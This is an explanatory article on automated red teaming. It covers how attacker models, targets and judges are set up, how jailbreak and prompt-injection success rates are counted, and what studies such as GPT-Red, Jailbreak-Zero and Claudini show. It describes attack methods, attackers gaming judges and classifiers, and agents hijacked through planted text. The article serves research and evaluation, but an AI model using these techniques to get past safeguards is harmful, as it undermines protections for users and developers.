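# Automated red teaming in which language models write the jailbreaks: how the studies are built and how far their results can be trusted

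## What an automated jailbreak study consists of

Automated red teaming uses software to search for inputs that make an AI system misbehave. The term comes from cybersecurity, where a red team plays the enemy. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines AI red teaming as a structured effort to find flaws in a system, often with adversarial methods. In one branch of this work, the software is itself a language model, the kind of program that generates a chatbot's text. One model writes messages intended to make a second model break its rules, and a judge decides which messages worked.

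Automated jailbreak tests began as a way to find faults. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) observes that researchers increasingly also use them to produce numbers, which they then cite as evidence that one system is safer than another. Two things make these numbers hard to interpret. A language model trained to refuse harmful requests may also refuse to write attacks, so safeguards can affect the tester as well as the system under test. The people who run the tests also often withhold the successful attacks, or the model that wrote them, so outsiders cannot repeat the result.

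### Attacker, target and judge

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. The attacker model is the language model that writes the jailbreak prompts or writes the code that produces them. The target is the system being tested. The judge decides whether an attempt succeeded, and may be a person, a classifier (a model trained to sort texts into categories) or another language model.

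The "target" in a study may be a model alone or a model with content filters around it, even when both go by the same product name. A refusal comes from the model itself, which has been trained to decline certain requests. A content filter is a separate classifier that checks the model's inputs or outputs and blocks what it recognises as forbidden. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how a developer can combine the two, placing filters and monitors around a safety-trained model so that one layer may stop an attack that another misses. An attack that works on the bare model may therefore fail against the product. Some testers have safeguards-off access, meaning that the developer disables some or all of the filters for them, so their results describe a system that the public never uses. By contrast, Microsoft's account of its own practice,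 *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), puts attacks on whole systems at the centre of red teaming.

### One attempt, from test item to verdict

In a hypothetical case, a shop runs a customer-service bot. Its system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's messages, contains a staff password and an order never to reveal it. A test item is one forbidden request or task that the attacker tries to get the target to fulfil, in this case revealing the password.

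The attacker model receives the test item, usually with some description of the bot, and writes a message. An input filter, if there is one, checks the message first and may block it. Otherwise the bot replies. It may refuse, talk about opening hours, or give the password away. An output filter may then block the reply. If the reply gets through, it goes to the judge, which compares it with the test item and returns a verdict, in the simplest case yes or no. In many designs, the reply and the verdict go back to the attacker model, which writes another message based on them. The loop ends when an attempt succeeds or the attacker has used up its attempt budget, which is the number of messages or samples, or the amount of computation, that the study allows for one test item.

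A study may record no successful attacks for several reasons. The bot may have refused every time. The input filter may have blocked messages that the bot would have answered, or the output filter may have blocked replies containing the password. The attacker model may also have declined to write an attack, or written a weak one. The success rate is zero in all these cases, although an attack that was never written provides no evidence about the bot, and a message blocked before it reached the bot provides no evidence of how the bot would have replied.

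A program can check the reply for the exact password here, but it would miss a reply that describes the word without writing it. A language model acting as the judge might credit the attacker with a password that the bot had made up. Most test items offer no exact string to search for. Human judges can be unreliable too. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), a study of human red teaming at Google DeepMind, cites earlier work in which raters often disagreed about whether an attack had succeeded. Chouldechova and colleagues accordingly treat the judge as an imperfect stand-in for the researchers' success criteria. They also distinguish the judge that scores the final result from any judge that guides the attacker during its search. If one judge does both jobs, the attacker practises exploiting the same errors that will later count in its favour.

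The password could also leak if the bot reads customer reviews. A stranger could plant an instruction in a review, and the bot might follow it while serving an innocent customer. This is a prompt injection, an instruction planted in material that a model reads, such as a web page, to divert it from its user's task. Papers differ on where prompt injection ends and jailbreaking begins. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) uses "direct" prompt injection for a user's attempt to override the developer's instructions, which would include the attack on the password bot, and reserves "jailbreak" for attempts to get content that a policy forbids. NIST has a separate term, "prompt extraction", for obtaining a hidden system prompt. Comparing two papers therefore requires checking what each one tested, since they may use the same label for different attacks.

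The term "attack success rate" can mean the share of attempts that succeed or the share of test items on which at least one attempt succeeds. Suppose a study makes twenty attempts on each of ten password-holding bots, even if an early attempt works. If six attempts succeed, spread over four bots, the success rate is 3% of attempts (six of 200) or 40% of test items (four of ten). OpenAI's work on its attacker model GPT-Red uses both measures. In an experiment on query budgets, with a different internal model as the attacker, Wallace and colleagues count the share of test items on which at least one attack succeeds. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), gives GPT-Red's own rate as an average over all its attempts.

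A rate per test item also tends to rise with the attempt budget, since each attempt is another chance to succeed, and it did so in the experiment by Wallace and colleagues. A bot that is jailbroken in 40% of cases after twenty attempts is much weaker than one that reaches that rate only after two thousand. Neither figure shows whether the attacker needed a new approach for each bot. An approach that works on many test items with little change is called a universal jailbreak, and it should worry a defender more than a few unrelated successes.

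### The first study of the kind

In February 2022, researchers at DeepMind and New York University published *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues), which later studies build on. *AdversaBench* (2026), a test suite, credits it with showing that one language model can generate adversarial inputs for another at scale.

Until then people had mostly written the tests, or the templates for them, by hand. Perez and colleagues called this effective but expensive, which limited the number and variety of failures people found. Their example was Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and took down within 16 hours, after hostile users had drawn racist and sexual messages from it. Microsoft said it had prepared for many kinds of abuse but overlooked that one. Generating hundreds of thousands of tests by machine might leave fewer such gaps.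 Perez and colleagues meant this to supplement the work of human testers. Anthropic relied on human testers that same year for *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), which gathered 38,961 attacks from 324 crowdworkers.

The target was a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters, the numerical values that a model learns in training. Gopher also served as the attacker and wrote questions that could open a conversation. As the judge, Perez and colleagues trained a much smaller version of Gopher, with 1.4 billion parameters, to recognise offensive replies. The attacker wrote half a million questions, the chatbot answered them, and the judge flagged 18,444 of the answers, or 3.7%. Other methods of generating questions raised the share, and Perez and colleagues reported tens of thousands of offensive replies in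 total. The design also worked with a simpler judge, a text-matching program. Among the answers to the same half million questions, it found 1,709 that repeated thirteen or more consecutive words from the training data.

In its simplest form, the study had no feedback loop, because the chatbot's replies did not affect the next question. Perez and colleagues then added one by training the attacker on the classifier's scores. In the most aggressive setting, more than 40% of questions drew an offensive reply, but 78% of those questions contained the same word, because the attacker had found one weakness and kept exploiting it. A gentler setting, which kept the attacker closer to its starting point, produced questions about as difficult and varied as those paid human adversaries had written for an earlier data set.

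The paper advises that if the classifier raises false alarms, it should only nominate candidates for people or other classifiers to check. Missed failures are a greater concern, since nobody goes back to look for them.

By present standards this was barely a jailbreak study. The chatbot was a pretrained model steered towards good behaviour by a hand-written text prefix, and the attacker was the same pretrained model with a different prefix or some further training. Neither had been trained to refuse, so refusals did not complicate the count. Later attackers, whether they write prompts or code, often start from models that have learned to refuse, which makes their results harder to interpret.

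### What the results are for

A developer may run an automated jailbreak study to find failures, to compare models or defences, or to produce training data. Each purpose requires different evidence, so a study that serves one well can be nearly useless for another.

When the goal is to find failures, one successful attack is enough, provided that a person has read the exchange and agrees that something went wrong. The success rate hardly matters, and false alarms only take time to check. Perez and colleagues traced one offensive joke to 546 copies in the training data, which suggests removing those copies as a fix. A search that finds no failures is less useful. They treated such a result as evidence of low risk only on the kind of cases tested, and they noted that an outside adversary needs just one success.

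Comparing success rates is more demanding than searching for failures, because the rates themselves are the evidence. Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions. The two rates must measure comparable quantities, which rules out comparing a rate per attempt with a rate per test item, and each rate must be a valid measurement of its quantity. A judge that misses one success in ten does little damage to a search for failures, but it can reverse the order of two closely matched models if most of its misses fall on one of them.

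The third purpose is adversarial training, in which developers construct attacks and train a model to handle them properly. This requires many varied attacks, and its success is judged by how the trained model handles attacks it has not seen. OpenAI used the attacker model GPT-Red to generate prompt injections for training GPT-5.6. OpenAI reports that one in 2,000 (0.05%) of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections still works against GPT-5.6 Sol, one version of the trained model. However, this figure covers only the attacker used in training. Static replay, which means resending a fixed, stored set of attacks, would be even weaker evidence, because it would show only that the model now resists known attacks. The harder test is an adaptive attack, which changes in response to the particular defence it faces, preferably from an attacker that had no part in the training. Wallace and colleagues warn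 that models trained on small sets of attacks quickly overfit to the patterns in them and remain vulnerable to adaptive adversaries.

OpenAI also notes that attacks on a model can succeed less often simply because the model refuses more or can do less. The company therefore tested the model's ordinary capabilities and its handling of legitimate requests, and reports that the training left capabilities intact.

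The most aggressive attacker in the 2022 study shows that results can suit one purpose and not another. It gave the developers one real fault to repair. Its 40% would be a poor basis for ranking two chatbots, because so much of that figure depended on a single word. Training on its questions would have taught a model about little else.

### Questions to put to a study

Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, surveyed the field, found it unsettled what red teaming even means, and drew up a bank of questions to guide future exercises. For a study in which one language model attacks another, a reader can start with these:

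- What exactly was the target? Did the researchers attack the bare model or the model with its filters, and under which system prompt and settings?
- Which model attacked, and how much did it know about the target? How often did it refuse to write an attack, and how did the researchers count those refusals?
- Where did the test items come from, and does each describe something that the target really ought not to do?
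- How large was the attempt budget, and does it include practice? GPT-Red, for one, can try drafts on the target before it submits a final attack.
- Who or what judged the replies? Did the same judge guide the attacker, and how many verdicts did people check?
- Is the success rate a share of attempts or a share of test items?
- Does the conclusion concern the existence of a failure, the ranking of two systems or the effect of training, and did the researchers collect the evidence for that one?
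- What did the authors withhold, and what could another team still run? OpenAI keeps GPT-Red in-house, so an outside team can read how the company tested GPT-5.6 but cannot send the same attacker against it.

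## Attackers that write prompts

A team can get a language model to write jailbreak prompts by instructing a general model to attack or by training a model for the purpose. Researchers call the instructed kind a prompted attacker, and its parameters do not change. A trained attacker generates attacks against one or more targets while a training algorithm adjusts its parameters to favour the attacks that work. Perez and colleagues tried both in 2022. The choice determines most of a study's cost and affects what a high or low success rate can mean.

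### Instructing a model or training one

A prompted attacker needs no training run. The researchers write its instructions, add the test item and connect it to the target. In some designs it writes its messages without seeing any replies, while in others it sees the whole conversation so far, sometimes with a judge's score. It isn't trained on a reward, so it can improve only by using what is in the current conversation. The only cost is running the attacker, the target and the judge. Anyone with access to the same general model could do much the same, so a high success rate is good evidence of what an adversary without special resources can achieve. A low rate is weaker evidence that the target is safe, since the attacker may have been poor.

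An attack's measured success rate can depend heavily on which model writes the prompts. *Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta and Carnegie Mellon University, gave four openly available models the same task of attacking Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The test used 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public collection, and counted a request as broken if any of 30 prompts worked. Google's Gemma 3 27B broke 96.0% of the requests, while the older Vicuna 13B broke 30.5%. Replacing the attacker's instructions with those from an earlier method changed each figure by less than three percentage points. A team that had tried only Vicuna would have reported a rate about one third as high for the same target.

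A trained attacker usually learns by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries something, receives a numerical reward and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. The reward comes from a judge's verdict on the target's reply, so the attacker learns to elicit replies that the judge counts as successes. Training requires many exchanges with a target, but the attacker can be small. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey with later updates, describes trained attackers with one billion parameters that jailbroke much larger models. By contrast, OpenAI trained GPT-Red with computation on the scale of its largest reinforcement learning runs.

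Results from a trained attacker are closer to what a determined adversary could achieve, and a trained attacker may find failures that an untrained model would miss. But it may also have adapted to quirks of the targets it trained against or to errors of the judge that rewarded it, so a convincing study tests it on new targets and scenarios.

Prompted attackers became popular through the iterative methods of 2023 and 2024, in which an attacker model revises its prompt after each reply. Hu and colleagues treat PAIR and TAP, both from 2023, as the standard examples. PAIR refines one prompt at a time, while TAP explores a tree of revisions.

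Researchers disagree about whether such revision makes better use of a limited number of queries. Hu and colleagues had Gemma write a large batch of prompts in one pass and compared this with two iterative methods, allowing each the same number of queries to the attacker model. The single pass succeeded on 92.0% of test items against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 28.0% for PAIR and 37.5% for a 2024 method called AutoDAN-Turbo. Wallace and colleagues found the opposite when they allowed each attacker the same number of calls to the target. An attacker that could read the replies and revise its attack succeeded on more test items than one making independent attempts, and its lead grew as the number of calls increased.

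The two findings are compatible because the studies define their budgets differently. Hu and colleagues usually screen 1,000 prompts per test item on smaller stand-in models and send only the best 30 to the real target, so they generate many prompts but make few calls to the target. Wallace and colleagues count calls to the target. A report that one method is "more efficient" means little until the reader knows whether the attacker's prompts or the calls to the target were limited.

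### Four reasoning models against nine targets

*Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2026, *Nature Communications*) is the most detailed recent study of prompted attackers. Its main result is a jailbreak success rate of 97.14%. The attackers were four reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B. The nine targets were widely used models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B.

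Each attacker received instructions containing one test item, then held a ten-turn conversation with a target without further human involvement. The target received the full conversation history but not the test item, unless the attacker asked for it outright. The 70 test items included ten for each of seven kinds of harm, such as cybercrime, weapons and self-harm. Every attacker tried every item on every target, which produced 2,520 conversations and 25,200 replies to score.

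Three language models, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3, scored each reply from 0 to 5. The researchers counted a reply as a jailbreak only if it scored 5, which meant it gave detailed guidance that a layperson could follow. Since they report the average of the three judges' scores, a reply should need a 5 from all three. Many replies that broke a usage policy would have fallen short of this strict standard. The researchers also scored 100 randomly chosen replies themselves, and their average scores agreed closely with the judges' (an intraclass correlation of 0.925, where 1 is perfect agreement).

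Some models had several roles. Gemini 2.5 Flash was an attacker, a target and a judge. Grok 3 was a target and a judge, and it also drafted the test items, which the researchers then checked by hand. A model may judge its own replies more or less harshly than another model's, so small differences between targets should be read with some caution.

#### What 97.14% counts

Hagendorff and colleagues define their success rate as the number of instances that reach the maximum score, divided by the number of test items. They say the method reached that score "in all benchmark items except two", which is 68 of 70 items. This figure pools all the attackers and targets. Each item went through 36 conversations, one for each attacker-target pair, with ten replies in each. An item counts as a success if any of those 360 replies earned the top score.

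The headline figure of 97.14% means that, for nearly every harmful request on the list, at least one of the four attackers got a full answer from at least one of the nine targets. It is a fair measure of how much forbidden material someone could extract from the whole set of models, but not of how often a given attacker succeeds against a given target. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* repeats the figure as an "overall success rate" without giving the denominator, so readers could easily mistake it for the share of attacks that work.

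The rates for individual models vary far more than the headline suggests. The item counts in this table follow from the published percentages:

| Model | Role | Items with a top score, of 70 | Share of items |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Attacker, against all nine targets | 63 | 90% |
| Grok 3 Mini | Attacker, against all nine targets | 61 | 87.14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Attacker, against all nine targets | 50 | 71.43% |
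| Qwen3 235B | Attacker, against all nine targets | 9 | 12.86% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Target, against all four attackers | 63 | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Target, against all four attackers | 50 | 71.43% |
| Qwen3 30B | Target, against all four attackers | 50 | 71.43% |
| GPT-4o | Target, against all four attackers | 43 | 61.43% |
| o4-mini | Target, against all four attackers | 24 | 34.29% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Target, against all four attackers | 23 | 32.86% |
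| Claude 4 Sonnet | Target, against all four attackers | 2 | 2.86% |

The main text gives no such rate for the remaining two targets, Grok 3 and Llama 4 Maverick.

These figures are still pooled across targets. DeepSeek-R1's 90% means that it got a top-scoring reply from at least one of the nine targets on 63 of the 70 items. The statistical interval for DeepSeek-R1 in Hagendorff and colleagues' 2025 preprint confirms this reading. It runs from 80.77% to 95.07%, which matches 63 successes in 70 trials. Counting each item separately for each target would have given 630 trials and a much narrower interval.

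For each attacker-target pair, the preprint instead reports the highest score reached on each item, averaged over the 70 items. DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 Mini often averaged above 4.5 against weaker targets such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, while Qwen3 235B rarely averaged above 2 against any target. These averages don't determine success rates, because an average of 4.5 may come from many near misses or from a mixture of 5s and lower scores.

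The pooled figures still set limits, because a pair cannot have succeeded on more items than either of its members did in total. No attacker can have exceeded 2.86% against Claude 4 Sonnet, and DeepSeek-R1 cannot have exceeded 61.43% against GPT-4o. The four attackers together succeeded against GPT-4o on 43 items, so at least one of them must have succeeded on 11 or more. The best single attacker against GPT-4o therefore succeeded on between 16% and 61% of the items, well below 97%.

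Counting replies gives much lower numbers again. Cybercrime had the most top scores of the seven categories, at 7.89% of the targets' replies, and drugs had the fewest, at 2.31%. This is a strict measure of the attackers' success, since many turns only prepare for a request or follow one up. *AB jailbreaking*, which tested a different attack on five small open models, reports a similar gap. On average, its attack succeeded on 93% of test items but with 55.7% of the individual prompt variants.

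#### How the attackers differed

The ranking of the attackers depends on the measure. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on the most items, but Grok 3 Mini had the higher average score over all replies, 2.192 against 1.845. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to stop asking once they had succeeded, which lowered their averages, while Grok 3 Mini kept asking for more. Qwen3 235B often revealed its plan to the target, and sometimes it confused its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. Its average score was 0.55, and it received 2,003 refusals, compared with 801 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

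The targets differed as much. Claude 4 Sonnet refused in 50.18% of its replies and DeepSeek-V3 in 4.18%, and targets that refused more were generally jailbroken less often. Grok 3 attached a disclaimer to 60.29% of its replies, such as a note that the content was fictional, but the disclaimers did not make the content harmless.

#### The control conditions

Hagendorff and colleagues ran two controls. In one, they gave each test item directly to the targets, without an attacker. Average scores were below 0.6 for every target, and even DeepSeek-V3, the most compliant, gave a top-scoring answer to only three items. The test items were therefore requests that the targets would normally decline. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of the attackers' persuasion, because a direct request gives the target one chance to fail, whereas the pooled rate for a target rests on 40 replies per item.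 A control that sent as many plain requests would have separated persuasion from repetition.

The other control replaced the reasoning models with DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary language model, under the same instructions. Only four of 900 replies earned the top score, and Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that advanced reasoning is essential for high success rates. One substitute attacker tested on a random subset of items can't establish that. DeepSeek-V3 also averaged 0.885, better than Qwen3 235B did with reasoning, so reasoning may well help but was clearly not enough by itself.

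The word "autonomous" in the title also needs some qualification. The attackers worked without supervision once a conversation had begun, but much of the human expertise had already gone into their instructions, which the researchers had tested and refined extensively. Attackers given only a brief order to jailbreak the target did not appear to succeed. Hagendorff and colleagues distinguish their design from GOAT, a prompted attacker from 2024 whose instructions prescribed the strategies. But their own instructions also suggested strategies, and they found that the attackers mostly kept to these.

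They also argue that their results show an "alignment regression", in which more capable models become better at undoing other models' safeguards. The concern is reasonable, but the experiment did not test for a trend. It compared four attackers from four developers, without measuring their general capability or comparing successive models from one developer.

Hagendorff and colleagues also ran a small test of a defence, attaching a fixed safety instruction to every message that reached the target. They used DeepSeek-R1 as the attacker on ten of the items. Five of 900 messages produced a top score, and the average of the highest scores fell from 4.019 to 2.552. They leave open how much such an instruction would reduce the target's helpfulness to ordinary users.

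### Why trained attackers repeat themselves

Rewarding an attacker only for success does not encourage it to vary its attacks. Once it has found one that works, a slight rewording will probably work too and earn the same reward, while a new idea will probably fail. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever has earned a reward so far, so the attacker's output narrows. Perez and colleagues' most aggressive attacker, which relied on a single word, was an early example.

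In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained attackers the size of GPT-3.5 against GPT-4 Turbo and measured both the success and the variety of the attacks. To measure variety, they converted each attack into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and calculated how far apart the embeddings were. A score of 0 would mean that all the attacks were the same. Because two attacks can differ in subject and still use the same trick, they also measured variety in style by removing the part of each embedding that reflected the attack's goal and comparing what was left.

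In the OpenAI team's jailbreak experiment, an untrained attacker with one example to follow scored 0.24 for diversity but succeeded in only 1% of attempts. An attacker rewarded for success alone succeeded in 96%, but its diversity was only 0.02. The team then gave attackers a wide range of specific goals and rewarded them for differing from their own earlier attempts. The version that concentrated on style succeeded in 79% of attempts, with a diversity of 0.14. Its style score was 0.48, compared with 0.05 for the attacker rewarded for success alone.

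These success rates depend on a lenient definition of success. An attempt counted if OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged the target's reply as unsafe in any category, whether or not the reply fulfilled the attacker's assigned goal. When Beutel and colleagues checked for the assigned goal instead, the rates of their multi-step attackers dropped to 3%, and the attacker trained purely for success scored zero. The attackers had mostly learned to trigger the classifier while ignoring the assigned goal, so the 79% figure overstates how often the attacker could produce a requested result.

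Their diversity scores also have limits. An earlier method that discourages repetition scored as fairly varied, but its attacks seemed much alike to human readers. Results also varied considerably between training runs. Over three runs, that method had an average success rate of 69%, with a spread of 42 points either way. A single run could therefore make a method look excellent or useless by chance.

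*Jailbreak-Zero* replaces the fixed list of test items with 14 written policies, each of which describes a whole class of forbidden content. The attacker may pursue anything that a policy forbids. Hu and colleagues argue that developers can train a model to refuse the items on a public list without making it safer in general, and that a policy is harder to memorise. They measure three things besides the success rate:

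- Coverage is the share of policies for which more than a tenth of the generated prompts succeed, after the removal of near-duplicates.
- Diversity is the number of distinct topics among up to 1,000 successful prompts, as counted by a program that groups similar embeddings.
- Fidelity indicates how closely the prompts resemble what real users write. It compares how predictable real and generated prompts are to a language model trained on real ones, and higher values mean a closer resemblance.

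The main experiment used Gemma 3 27B as the attacker and Llama 3.1 8B as the target. A prompt counted as successful only if the judge found all five of the target's sampled replies unsafe.

| Attacker | Policies covered, of 14 | Average success rate (share of prompts) | Diversity (topics) | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted only | 9 | 21.1% | 196 | 0.475 |
| Trained for success | 13 | 56.2% | 182 | 0.433 |
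| Trained for success, diversity and fidelity | 12 | 48.4% | 321 | 0.506 |

Training for success alone more than doubled the success rate but somewhat reduced variety and realism. Adding the other two aims lowered the success rate by about eight points and produced many more topics. Hu and colleagues suggest putting coverage first when looking for risks, diversity when collecting training data, and fidelity when estimating how often real users will meet a violation. The number of topics depends on a setting in the grouping program, so it is mainly useful for comparing attackers within the study.

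The abstract of *Jailbreak-Zero* reports much higher success rates, 99.5% against GPT-4o and 96.0% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These come from the HarmBench experiment, which counts a test item as broken if any of 30 preselected prompts works. They are not comparable with the 21.1% in the table, which is for the same prompted attacker but measures the share of single prompts that succeeded under a stricter rule. Rates were lower for newer targets, at 56.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 14% to 23% for GPT-5 with little reasoning. The rate for GPT-5 at medium reasoning was 0%, but the service rejected most of the prompts with an error message before the model produced any output. As Hu and colleagues suspect, this result is probably due to a filter.

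### GPT-Red: training the attacker and the defenders together

OpenAI has used automated attackers on its products for some time. It credits its internal red teaming with finding a class of prompt injections against the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas, which led to a security update. GPT-Red, presented in July 2026, is a much larger effort of the same kind. It changes the model under attack to keep the attacker from settling on one trick.

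Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red by self-play, in which attacker and defenders learn at the same time. Each round begins with a task for a defender, such as a web search, and a place where an outsider could plant text, such as one of the search results. GPT-Red receives an aim, the user's latest message and the original text at that place. It can try drafts on the defender and read the results, but it is rewarded only if the attack it finally submits causes a real failure. It gets nothing if it breaks the rules of the scenario, for instance by altering text that an outsider could not reach. The defender is rewarded for both resisting the attack and finishing the user's task, so it gains little by refusing to work. When the defenders learn to resist an attack, that attack stops earning rewards and GPT-Red has to find another. Training against many different defenders also keeps GPT-Red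 from adapting to the quirks of one.

GPT-Red sometimes had access to the full record of the defender's actions, and often to the probabilities the defender assigned to its own words. An outsider attacking a finished product would seldom have this much access. Few outsiders could afford the training either. OpenAI describes it as the largest documented safety training run for a language model.

#### The comparison with human testers

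OpenAI tested GPT-Red outside its training by rebuilding the scenarios of a public 2025 contest in which people had tried to plant instructions for AI agents. The target was GPT-5.1. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the human testers in 13%.

Training explains only part of the large gap between GPT-Red and the human testers. GPT-5.5, a general model given instructions, roughly matched the testers when it could submit only one attack, and did better once it could try drafts on the target. Some of GPT-Red's advantage over people therefore comes from being able to test drafts. Training added to that advantage, since GPT-Red beat GPT-5.5 at the same number of calls to the target and also tended to make more calls. The announcement gives no attempt budget for the human testers, so the result compares two ways of working and is weak evidence of how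 skilled people and machines would be with equal opportunities.

Two further tests support the claim that GPT-Red works on unfamiliar systems. In the first, OpenAI let it attack a vending machine managed by an AI agent in the company's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red achieved all three of its aims against the live machine, including cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and cancelling another customer's order. In the second, which used ten new scenarios, GPT-Red stole data from a coding agent in more of them than GPT-5.5 did. These are small samples, but a single successful attack is enough to show that a live system is vulnerable.

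#### What the 0.05% covers

Subtracting GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.05% failure rate from the 84% contest result would not show how much training on GPT-Red's attacks helped, because the two figures cover different kinds of attack and are counted differently. The 84% is the share of scenarios in which indirect injections, planted in material that an agent reads, succeeded against GPT-5.1. The 0.05% is the share of attempts in which direct injections, which arrive in the user's own messages, succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had trained on GPT-Red's attacks.

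Even a success rate of one in 2,000 can matter if an attacker can try many times. If the attempts were independent, 1,000 of them would give a 39% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, so the true chance could be higher or lower.

OpenAI's other results for the same model are less striking. An early version of GPT-Red discovered one class of direct injection that worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time. OpenAI reports that this class succeeds "below 10%" of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. That upper limit is 200 times the average success rate of all GPT-Red's direct injections against the model. GPT-5.6 Sol also resists more than 97% of the attacks in several sets of indirect injections. It is much harder to attack than its predecessors, but its failure rate depends heavily on which attacks a tester chooses.

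All these figures concern prompt injection. They do not measure how easily someone could get GPT-5.6 Sol to explain how to make a weapon, the kind of request Hagendorff and colleagues tested. The 0.05% also comes from the attacker used in training, so a different attacker, or one that had practised on GPT-5.6 Sol itself, might do considerably better.

An experiment in *Jailbreak-Zero*, on a small model and with jailbreaks, gives some idea of how much retraining an attacker can help. Hu and colleagues trained a Llama model to refuse the successful prompts from each round of attack, then attacked it again. After two rounds, the success rate of the prompted attacker had fallen from 21.1% to 13.7% of prompts. The success rate of a trained attacker, which was retrained on the hardened model each time, fell from 48.4% to 39.4%.

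## Attackers that write code

A language model can also attack a target by writing a program that searches for jailbreaks, rather than composing them itself. It runs the program, reads the results and revises the code, for perhaps a hundred rounds. Researchers call a model that uses tools over many steps in this way an agent.

A successful coding agent produces a method that other people can run without the agent on new test items, and perhaps on new targets, whereas a successful prompted attacker produces a message that worked on one test item. A study of coding agents therefore has two stages, developing the method and testing it, and its result can be trusted only to the extent that the two are kept separate.

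### The parts of the loop

The recent designs follow "autoresearch", a program that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026 so that a coding agent could improve the training of a small language model. Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026), in *Claudini*, applied the idea to attacks. Their loop has four parts:

- The library holds earlier attack methods as working code, together with their results. Each new method joins the library, so the agent can also build on its own work.
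- The scoring script runs a method and returns a number called a loss, which falls as the target's output gets closer to the one the attacker wants. A loss can show progress before any attack has succeeded, which a success rate cannot.
- The compute budget fixes how much calculation a method may use on each attack, so that no method wins merely by running longer.
- The held-out tests use test items, and sometimes models, that the agent never sees. They show whether a method works in general or only where the agent developed it.

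In most of the experiments, the agent was Claude Opus 4.6, running in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. It worked without supervision, although the researchers could step in if it got stuck or began to game the score.

### A test against a safety classifier

The target in the main jailbreak experiment was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an openly available OpenAI model that reads a safety policy and a message and decides whether the message is safe. Developers can use it as a content filter. An attack succeeded if the classifier passed a harmful request as safe. A successful attack would not necessarily produce a harmful answer, because the model behind the filter may still refuse the request.

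The library began with 33 methods published between 2019 and 2026. The agent developed new ones on a single harmful request. The final test used 40 other requests, all related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and each attack could use 300 times as much computation. Panfilov and colleagues ran the loop twice, for 100 iterations each time, and the second agent could not see the first agent's work.

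The table gives the results for three of the earlier methods, including the best, and for the best method from each run. The success rate is the share of the 40 test items on which the attack succeeded. The last column gives a 95% Wilson interval, a standard estimate of the range that probably contains the true rate.

| Method | Loss in development | Loss on held-out requests | Successes, of 40 | 95% interval |
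|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-GCG (best earlier method) | 0.02 | 0.91 | 19 (47.5%) | 33–62% |
| MAC (earlier method) | 0.03 | 1.02 | 16 (40%) | 26–55% |
| TAO (earlier method) | 0.01 | 1.23 | 12 (30%) | 18–45% |
| Agent's best, first run | 0.30 | 0.37 | 30 (75%) | 60–86% |
| Agent's best, second run | 0.13 | 0.23 | 32 (80%) | 65–90% |

The earlier methods almost solved the one request used in development but did much worse on new requests. The agents' methods did better on new requests despite lower development scores, so a study that reported only development scores would have wrongly ranked the earlier methods higher.

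Forty requests is a small test. The second run's interval lies just above that of the best earlier method, while the first run's overlaps it slightly. But every method faced the same requests, so comparing results request by request is more informative than comparing intervals. The totals alone allow a cautious version of that comparison, which assumes that the two sets of successes overlapped as little as possible. Under that assumption, two equally good methods would differ by at least 13 requests, the second run's lead, about 2% of the time, and by at least 11, the first run's lead, about 7% of the time.

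### Choosing the winner on the test set

For each run, Panfilov and colleagues report the method with the highest success rate on the 40 held-out requests. The agent never saw those requests, but the researchers used them to choose which method to report. The highest of many scores on the same test tends to be partly due to luck, so it overstates how well the method would do on new requests.

This inflation can be large on a test of this size. If a run produced ten methods, each with a true success rate of 70%, chance would typically move each score by about seven points in either direction, and the best score would average about 81%. The real inflation is probably smaller, because methods from one run resemble each other and tend to succeed and fail on the same requests. It also depends on how many versions went through the final test. According to the paper's general description of the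 procedure, every method did. The paper gives 100 iterations per run, but its family tree for the first run contains 189 versions.

Selection is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 47.5% and 80%. A method with a true success rate of 47.5% would reach 32 successes in 40 only about once in 40,000 tests, so even the best of 189 such methods would rarely do so. Selection also raised the earlier methods' figure to some extent, since 47.5% was the best of 33 results. The agents' methods are therefore probably better than the earlier ones, but 80% is probably several points above the best one's true success rate.

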